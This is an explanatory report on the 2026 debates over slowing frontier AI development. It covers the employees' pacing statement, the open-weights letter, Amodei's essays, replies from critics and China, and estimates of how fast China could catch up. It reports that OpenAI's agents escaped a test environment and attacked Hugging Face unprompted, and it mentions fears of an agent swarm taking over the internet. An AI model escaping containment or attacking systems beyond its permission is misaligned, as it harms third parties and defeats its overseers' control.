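The employees' statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting AI. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for managing the pace of frontier AI development.

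The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did so, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, and governments to build the means of tracking them in the meantime. The employees asked for the tools first, with any slowdown to come later, which makes their request easier to accept and answers one of the best criticisms of the earlier letter. But they did not say what the tools should measure, who would use them or what would trigger a slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the statement but called "pace" a weasel word and thought it should have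 mentioned the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but replied that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 1,224 the next day and, by Willison's account, 1,324 on 2 August. On the first evening, Anthropic's signatories made up about 10% of the staff that LinkedIn listed for the company, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

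### Who backed which request

The employee counts in this table come from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. They include people who signed anonymously.

| Company | Open-weights letter | Pacing statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed by 27 July | Endorsed; 330 employees |
| Google | Signed by 27 July | 191 employees |
| Meta | Signed on 24 July | 62 employees |
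| Microsoft | Signed on 24 July | At least 1 employee |
| Amazon | Signed by 2 August | At least 1 employee |
| SpaceX | Signed by 27 July | Mowshowitz noted its absence |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed; 533 employees |

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the pacing statement as companies, so OpenAI was the only one of these seven to back both texts officially. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

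Google and Meta signed one letter, and some of their employees signed the other. These signatures are weak evidence of either company's view of pacing. Employees can support a slowdown that their employer does not, and companies that sell cloud computing have obvious reasons to favor open models.

### Whether the two requests conflict

A government could grant the requests in both letters. The companies asked it not to restrict open models too early, while the employees asked it to develop tools for a slowdown that might never happen and did not mention open weights. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the letters as "opposite instincts" from the same firms, but the letters' wording doesn't support that description.

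The conflict could come later, when someone used the tools. The employees wanted to pace progress across the whole frontier, and K3 was close to that frontier. A slowdown limited to closed laboratories would leave open developers free to catch up and overtake them. OpenAI seems to have expected open developers to be involved, since its endorsement names the "open-source community" among those who should help develop the tools.

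An agreement that forbade Moonshot to train anything stronger than K3 for a year would still let it publish K3, and anyone could still fine-tune K3 below the agreement's limit. The companies' letter defends access to existing models, so a signatory could accept this agreement without contradiction, but might well call it a premature restriction. An agreement that also forbade Moonshot to publish its models would conflict with the letter much more directly.

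Automated research weakens the distinction between training a model and publishing one. Alexander noted that people with an open model can use it but lack the computing power to become a frontier laboratory. If a published model could do the work of AI researchers, a group with enough chips would no longer need to hire them. A government that wanted to pace "automated AI development" would then have to monitor how people used existing models as well as what they trained. Chips would still limit how far such a group could get, so controls on computing power would remain the most practical tool.

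### China, motives and "doom"

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" K3 gave this question more force than it had in 2023, when the best Chinese models were much further behind. It is a good objection to an American slowdown, but the employees had asked for an international effort and acknowledged that countries would not slow down alone. Ball, who signed, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first and that other countries would follow. He and the other signatories did not explain why either government would agree.

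Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies that "they could just stop". They could, and Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training. But a company that stops alone gives up its lead without stopping its competitors. Mowshowitz compared the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which a group can catch a stag only if everyone takes part, and anyone who tries without the others gets nothing. Still, Sinofsky's remark shows that the companies could have offered more than a request to Washington. In September Amodei published an essay with steps for companies as well as governments.

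People accused both groups of self-interest. Critics of the pacing statement thought leading laboratories were trying to keep competitors out. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed it, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he simply agreed with the statement and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was just as sceptical of the other group's motives. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Replit, a software company that builds on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure Chinese competition put on prices. OpenAI had reason to fear more government control over releases after delays to its GPT-5.6.

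These motives are real, but they don't determine whether the arguments are right. Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. A fixed ceiling would weaken their position by holding them in place while others caught up. A rule that allowed every developer the same rate of improvement would keep them ahead for as long as it lasted. The employees specified neither, and a critic could reasonably ask which their employers preferred.

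Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the New York Times that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". In a newspaper essay he argued that the greatest danger was concentration of power, and that openness made people safer. His argument was about who may use AI, which the employees had not proposed to limit. But an authority able to slow every frontier laboratory would be powerful, and Zuckerberg could fairly ask who would control it. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the pacing statement the same day.

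### Mowshowitz on exempting open models

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in an emergency. The bill covers only models that a company hosts, so it would exempt copies of open-weight models that run elsewhere, which are impossible to shut down. California's legislature had made much the same concession in 2024.

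Mowshowitz supported the bill but expected open-source advocates to attack even laws that exempted them, because they feared a regulator would later change the definitions. He argued that no law could do both things they were asking for, which were to guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials learn about it, and to deal with catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks.

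The argument depends on open models becoming capable of causing a catastrophe. Mowshowitz expected them to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. Anton Leicht, whom he quotes, thought that almost nobody was trying to ban open source, but that states would not let developers publish models above some level of risk. Only someone who thinks AI will never reach that level has a good reply to the argument, because publishing a dangerous model does not make it harmless.

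The law could restrict training instead of publication. If governments stopped all developers from training models above a dangerous level, everything below that level could remain free to download. Open developers, OpenAI and Anthropic would all give up stronger models. A supporter of open weights might prefer this to Amodei's tests, which could let closed laboratories continue while blocking open releases. But governments would have to choose the level before anyone had trained a model that crossed it, and the limit would have to bind Moonshot as well as American companies.

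Alexander thought open weights would probably prove unsustainable, but he did not want to spend political effort on banning them in advance. He expected that criminals would first use open models to cause limited damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and that governments would then react quickly. He made an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which might give no warning.

Under his plan, the models that cause the first damage would stay in circulation, along with any others that developers publish before governments act. The plan could still work if those models do only limited damage and the next generation would do much more. But governments would then need to stop the next generation within months, in both the United States and China, and the employees had written their statement because nobody yet had the tools to do that.

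## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI and the replies to it

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow frontier AI development. In July he had signed the employees' statement, which asked for the tools to do this, and his essay proposed steps for using them. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Defenders of open-weight models objected that his plan would shut them out, and analysts in China accused him of protecting America's lead.

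### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without being asked to attack it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

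His plan has three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access it gives its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. For the second step, the US government would have to waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The New Indian Express lists four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted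 bioweapons to a full pause. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. As Infobae pointed out, this lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense", because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that period could barely act on their own, and he compared studying them for signs of deception to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for such research and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He therefore objected to the 2023 letter because he thought the pause would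 not have achieved its purpose, not because of leaked weights or doubts about enforcement.

### The missing words

Xataka reports that the words "open weights" do not appear in Amodei's essay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* likewise says that he does not mention open-source models. His introduction and the summary of his three steps refer only to companies and the models they build.

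This probably doesn't mean he wanted to exempt open models. In his July statement, *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he discussed them at length and asked for the same tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But someone who read only the September essay could not tell whether the plan would still allow a company to publish a frontier model.

### Certifying a model that anyone can change

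Amodei's proposals, according to Xataka, include "capability checkpoints", which require a model that reaches a certain level of ability to be certified as having particular alignment properties. The main objection from the open side is that a closed laboratory can meet this requirement but a publisher of weights cannot, an argument that Xataka makes and credits mainly to an analysis by VentureBeat.

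Suppose the checkpoint applies to any model able to break into a company's network without human help. A closed laboratory trains its model to refuse such requests, filters what users send and watches for suspicious accounts. An auditor certifies that these safeguards work. The certificate then holds for every copy in use, because the laboratory runs them all.

If another developer trains an equally capable model with equally good refusals and publishes the weights, the auditor can certify the file as released. But someone could fine-tune the refusals away a week later and share the result, which the certificate wouldn't cover. The regulator could accept a certificate for the original file only, which would do little to stop an attacker. Or it could require the safeguards to survive any change a user might make, which developers don't know how to guarantee. That requirement would end open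 release above the checkpoint, even if no law mentioned open weights.

This is a good account of what might happen, but it doesn't apply to every kind of certificate. An auditor can also test what a model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in 2025. An open model can pass because the result doesn't depend on safeguards, though fewer of the strongest models will pass as models improve.

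The evaluators are a smaller problem for open-weight developers. They would examine a company's training methods and internal incidents, which companies that publish weights also have. Mistral or Moonshot could host evaluators as easily as Anthropic could, if it were willing to pay for the extra work.

Xataka also compares the plan with California's Senate Bill 1047, which it says Governor Newsom vetoed because of the effect on small developers and open source. That was not his stated objection. A closer parallel is the bill's rule on modified copies, which would have left developers responsible for most modified copies of their models.

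Xataka also objects to who would set the limits. The antitrust waiver would bring American frontier laboratories together, and companies outside that group, such as Mistral, would have to live with limits they had no part in choosing. Mistral had just raised €3 billion by promising Europeans AI they could run themselves. Xataka's objection is reasonable if companies write the rules, but much less so if a legislature does.

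One way to protect small developers is to exempt them. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer, and its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *AI #179 Part 2*. But a company that gives its model away may earn little from it, so a revenue threshold could exempt a free model that is just as dangerous as one it covers.

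Xataka also argues that slowing open models would not necessarily slow China, because the weights of Qwen and DeepSeek are already on servers and hard drives everywhere. It expects the rules to hold back open developers in America and Europe instead. That is true of rules that bind only those developers, but a limit that China accepted would also cover future Chinese models.

### The charge of market protection

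David Sacks, the White House adviser, told supporters of the plan to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic" and called it regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted him with approval and interviewed several Chinese analysts who agreed. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the American companies wanted to turn a short lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University expected audits and safety tests to slow competitors more than the leading companies, which could easily afford them.

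Anthropic's finances made the charge plausible. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and the essay appeared the day after those plans became known. Zhang thought it would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. The company had also signed contracts for computing power, including one with Lambda for $35 billion and one with Nscale for $45 billion. The Wall Street Journal noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

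Open models give a company like Anthropic a reason to want protection from competition. According to Xataka, output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs 150 times less than output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, said that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held". But he added that the companies "don't have huge moats" and were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A Google researcher had also used the word "moat" in 2023.

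The American Conservative, whose article predicts an "AI cartel", also questioned whether the evaluators would be independent. It reported that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that its findings are wrong. But a competitor that publishes weights could fairly ask for a different evaluator, and a Chinese competitor almost certainly would.

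President Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express and Global Times both cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries commonly obtain regulation for their own benefit. On his theory, a company that asks for rules is behaving normally and may expect to profit from them.

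Amodei had anticipated some of this when he acknowledged in the essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His July statement contains a better reply, since he had opposed a ban on businesses using Chinese open models even though the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

That is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but not against every version, because he also supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would hurt the same competitors.

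The plan's effect on competition depends on whom it binds. If only American laboratories agreed to slow down, Anthropic would hold itself back while DeepSeek and Moonshot carried on. A company that wanted only to protect its market would be foolish to ask for this. If the limits covered every developer, or if chip controls held the Chinese ones back, the leaders could keep their positions while giving up less. The September essay contains elements of both versions, so critics who call the whole plan a cartel should say which one they mean.

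### The response from China

Two days after the essay appeared, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. He was replying to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, so his remark was not a refusal to limit training.

Global Times contrasted the American call for limits with China's open models, which people can download and adapt to their own data. It cited Hugging Face's spring report, in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said China was now too large a supplier for anyone to exclude. The newspaper concluded that barriers built in the name of safety could not stop Chinese open-source development.

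Chinese developers gave no sign of slowing down. ChinaTalk, summarizing a podcast recorded that week, described Z.ai and Moonshot as "turning the crank". Neither company had much reason to stop, since Amodei had not directly asked them for anything and wanted to deny them chips whatever they did.

The New Indian Express thought this was the plan's central weakness, because Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It cited a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints. This outcome ends if the follower comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut. The newspaper counted three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information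 with Beijing.

It also doubted that anyone could verify a speed limit. Satellites could count the missiles covered by SALT, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Published weights help a little, because anyone can test a downloaded model. Foreign inspectors could measure what Moonshot had released without visiting Beijing, though they would still not know what it had withheld.

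### What followers do when leaders slow

The claim that China would simply catch up assumes that Chinese companies make progress on their own. An analysis published by ChinaTalk in the autumn disputed this, comparing them to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by drafting, or riding close behind the leader to face less wind.

Distillation is one form of drafting. A company a few months behind can also copy methods others have proved, and buy training data and practice tasks after their price has fallen. Its engineers can read blog posts, and spies can steal secrets. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy.

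The analysis relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of this:

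13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

The sum nearly matches the average lag of about seven months that Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American models. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, so the ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months, which would make the lag about nine months. In that case, either distillation recovers only four months, or Chinese companies would be more than 15 months behind without it and compute alone doesn't explain the American lead.

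The estimate also assumes that Chinese engineers use each chip about as well as American ones do. ChinaTalk finds this reasonable because a company with more chips can run more experiments, although DeepSeek's record gives some reason to doubt it. IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. The figures are for Chinese models rather than open models, which have had a shorter average lag of about four months.

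If the estimate is roughly right, it changes how long an American slowdown could last before a Chinese company took the lead. Let g be the number of months by which Chinese companies would trail if they had to work alone, and s the speed of American progress after the slowdown as a share of its normal speed. If Chinese companies keep up their usual pace, they overtake after t months, when:

t − g = s × t, so t = g / (1 − s)

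| American progress | If Chinese companies are 7 months behind and don't depend on American models | If they are 13 months behind on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 52 months |

The delay gained is the same in every row, either 7 months or 13. At half speed, American laboratories would take 26 months to make 13 months' worth of progress, a delay of 13 months. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. On these figures, the United States could gain one year by acting alone, but only if Chinese companies depend on American models as much as IFP thinks.

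A downloadable model that matched the best American one would arrive much sooner than one that surpassed it. In a complete halt, Chinese companies might match the existing American models in about seven months by distilling them, but would surpass them only after about 13 months, when their own research had caught up. A halt meant to keep the latest hacking abilities away from criminals would therefore fail much earlier than one meant to prevent more powerful models. The 13-month estimate may be too high, because a company that has matched the American models by distilling them can use the better model in its own research.

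ChinaTalk discusses measures milder than a halt, including limits on laboratories' use of computing power or of AI that automates research. Each improvement in capability requires multiplying the computing power, so giving some up reduces capability less than one might expect. If sixteen times the computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three. American laboratories could therefore give up half their computing power and lose about three months of their lead.

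The other measure is to hold finished models back for testing. If drafting behind American companies gains Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese companies would get the models they learn from about six months later, and the gap might stay roughly the same. New open models would be weaker than they would otherwise have been, even without restrictions on them. The analysis concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China, but the evidence on distillation does not yet support so strong a claim.

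Blocking distillation could have the same effect on open models without any slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI hired people to try to recover the hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

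These measures do not fully prevent copying in programming, where Chinese companies seem to have copied most. A customer can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on those steps. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk puts one alleged campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, compared with 16 million for all the Chinese companies in Anthropic's February disclosure. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped the copying, open models would fall further behind, and opponents of a slowdown would lose much of their argument about how quickly China could catch up.

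### Gold's proposal to open every model on sale

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds computing infrastructure for AI, published the opposite proposal on the day of Amodei's essay. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asked Amodei to support a law under which any model a company offers to the public must have open weights. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of Fable on the day it went on sale, and OpenAI would have to do the same for Astra. Models used only internally would be exempt.

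Gold argued that every other way of slowing frontier AI would end in regulatory capture. The leading laboratories would help write the rules on compute or evaluators because nobody else understands the details. Each incident would lead to another rule, and only large companies could afford the lawyers to keep up. He claimed that his own law would slow things down and had "nothing in it to game or dodge".

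He does not explain why it would slow things down, but the likely reason is financial. Once the weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how competition among such companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A developer that could charge little more than that would struggle to recover the cost of training, and investors would be less willing to fund the next, larger run.

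That might well slow Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling access to their models. It would have less effect on Google, which can pay for training from its other businesses, and none on a Chinese company that sells nothing in the United States. A government that wanted a powerful military model could pay for one.

The exemption for internal models is a bigger weakness. Amodei's first concern was AI that helps build its successor, and a company can use a model this way without selling it to anyone. Gold's law would give the company a reason to keep its best system private and sell the results instead, such as finished software or new drugs. The company might also offer the model only to selected businesses and argue that they were not the public. So companies could still evade the law, and it would push them to do the most worrying work in private.

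The law would also help companies behind the frontier. Chinese companies could download Fable and study or fine-tune it directly instead of distilling it through an API. The lag between open and closed models on the market would disappear, and every safeguard that relied on monitoring customers would stop working. Gold's proposal has some logic as a way to reduce spending on training, but it would help a dangerous ability spread before defenders are ready.

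The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a more cautious exchange. Laboratories would receive the antitrust protection they need to coordinate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal is compatible with slowing the frontier, although the institute's goal is to win users back from Qwen and DeepSeek. Companies could use the legal protection to agree on limits for their newest models while publishing older ones. The institute admits that few models would be at once strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the frontier.

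### Washington from September to December

The US government did not adopt Amodei's plan. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 308-word text. It asks advanced laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress, according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law". It also leaves every company free to publish its weights.

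The United States and China agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help if a downloaded model caused damage in both countries, but it does not limit what either country's developers may train or release. Chip controls might affect open releases more. Tom's Hardware reported that by November OpenAI supported a bipartisan effort in Congress to further restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

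On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

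This time Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its own next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI said a few hours later that it had taken a similar step. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead. The postponement weakens the complaint that Anthropic wanted only others to slow down, though a company can delay one training run without giving up much. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

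Amodei wants Congress to slow AI development by requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, so that people can study a new model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of most research on future models for 14 days.

Such a rule would hardly affect open models while they trail the frontier. If an open model took the lead, its developer could obey the rule, but anyone who downloaded the weights could use the model for AI research the same day, which would defeat the rule's purpose. To prevent this, the law would have to delay publication for the same 60 to 90 days. Open developers could probably accept that, because they could still publish a few months later.

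Two other proposals would be much harder on open-weight AI. Amodei wants the government to block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI likewise wrote that progress beyond successive thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Amodei also wants auditors to stage cyberattacks on laboratories to test how well they protect their weights from theft.

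This makes the certification objection stronger than it was in September. A developer might one day train a model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, but it cannot protect weights from theft after publishing them. If the law required a model above a threshold to stay secure for as long as people used it, nobody could legally publish the weights of such a model. Legislators who wanted to allow open release would have to require security only until an auditor had tested the model with its safeguards removed and found it safe enough to publish.

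## Who changed position between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the leading AI companies ignored a request to pause. By September 2026 the heads of several of them had said AI should advance more slowly. Over the same period OpenAI resumed publishing weights, while Meta, once the main Western publisher of open models, released a flagship model whose weights were not available to download.

The two tables below list dated statements and decisions. An empty cell means that evidence is missing, and the person may still have had a view.

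| On slowing AI | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Signed the pause letter | | Endorsed Amodei's call to slow down |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | | Agreed that slowing alone would let China get ahead | Called for slower progress, but no pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | | | Supported "pacing" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | | | Criticised rivals' talk of "doom" |
| Andrew Ng | Opposed the pause | Wanted democracies to clear obstacles to AI | |
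| Yann LeCun | Opposed the pause | | |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt | Researchers drafted a treaty for a halt | Soares wanted an option to stop |
| PauseAI | Began campaigning for a global pause | Still wanted a global pause | |

| On open release | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Musk) | | | Signed the open-weights letter |
| Anthropic | | Amodei called open weights mostly "a red herring" | Opposed a ban, wanted tests for all capable models |
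| OpenAI | Kept GPT-4 closed | Published gpt-oss | Signed the open-weights letter |
| Meta | Published Llama 2 | Published Llama 4; Zuckerberg urged care about later releases | Closed Muse Spark, open Muse Glimmer; signed the letter |
| Andrew Ng | Signed Mozilla's statement | Wanted investment in open technology | |
| Yann LeCun | Signed Mozilla's statement | | |
| Mozilla | Published its statement on openness | Lobbied the EU for open-source AI | Signed the open-weights letter |
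| Hugging Face | | Signed Mozilla's letter to the EU | Signed the open-weights letter |
| PauseAI | | Wanted approval before deployment | |

People who seem to have changed position may now want something different, may want the same thing but have a new opinion about what is feasible, or may only have changed their wording.

### Musk's endorsements

Musk signed the 2023 pause letter. In July 2026 SpaceX, which by then included his AI business, joined the companies defending open weights. On 12 September he answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", as Khaleej Times reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

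These positions are compatible, because neither the 2023 pause nor Amodei's plan would have forbidden anyone to publish an existing model. But Musk was now agreeing with an essay that rejected a pause. It is unclear from his three words whether he wanted less than in 2023 or thought that a slower pace was the most anyone could get.

According to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026), he soon made a more specific proposal that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers examine one another's systems before release. A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. The scheme would have required Moonshot to hand Kimi K3 to an American rival before publishing it. It would have delayed releases without limiting training.

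Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the call to slow down after President Trump rejected it. The testing proposal is a partial exception, but when the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in November, Musk replied only, "It's a Brave New World". Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026) adds that he had spent around $250 million supporting Republican candidates in that year's elections.

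Musk has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose a slowdown. In August he reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Slower frontier development would give SpaceX's models time to catch up. But Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, and could need less of it in a slowdown.

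### Meta's advice and Meta's practice

Meta published the weights of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 as a matter of policy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Three months later Meta was among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter, and Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that the defining question of the time was who would get access to superintelligent models.

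Fast Company Middle East called this ironic, because Meta had "largely given up on open models". It blamed the cost of frontier training, which companies and their investors can't easily recover from a free product. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic keep models closed better than it explains Meta's choice, since Meta makes its money from advertising. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that publishing Llama undercut Meta's closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Meta could have done the same with Muse Spark, but the hope of selling access, or the caution Zuckerberg had expressed in 2025, may have outweighed that advantage.

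A company can hold back one of its own models and oppose a law that would make others do the same without contradicting itself. But if Meta kept Muse Spark closed because publishing it seemed dangerous, that decision counts against Zuckerberg's argument that openness makes people safer.

In August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, so it had not abandoned open release. It now publishes some models and withholds others, as OpenAI does, but its advice to governments has changed far less than its practice.

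### OpenAI's two signatures

OpenAI returned to open-weight releases with gpt-oss in 2025, but it was late and somewhat hesitant in supporting the open-weights letter. On 23 July 2026, the day before the letter appeared, journalists asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a possible ban on Chinese models. He said that "having more models is a good thing" but avoided saying directly that he opposed a ban, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that as leaders in closed models they would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days.

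The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions that OpenAI "is also said to still be lobbying against open weights". The claim is weak because the article names no source for it, although The New York Times had reported that OpenAI pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

Hindustan Times also saw mixed motives in the letter's defense of distillation. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms. The signatories made an exception for unlawful copying, though, which is close to what OpenAI was alleging.

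OpenAI changed its position on openness less than its signing of the letter suggests. It kept its strongest models closed before and after July 2026, and the letter did not require it to publish the weights of another model.

When a reporter in Congress asked Altman whether he would discuss a deceleration of AI development with the White House, he answered, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and spoke instead of a need to "pace it". Mowshowitz quotes this exchange and notes from the same visit, in which Altman was open to mandatory tests before release but said that the "right version matters a lot". After Amodei's essay in September, Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

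He also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. According to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), he thought a listing then would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He made all these statements after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, so the attack may well have changed his view of the danger.

### Amodei's account of his own change

Amodei explained his change of mind in more detail than the other executives did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he described why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day act against its developers' wishes or help someone make a biological weapon, but he could not tell what form these dangers would take. He therefore thought that laws written too early might require useless paperwork and miss the real risks.

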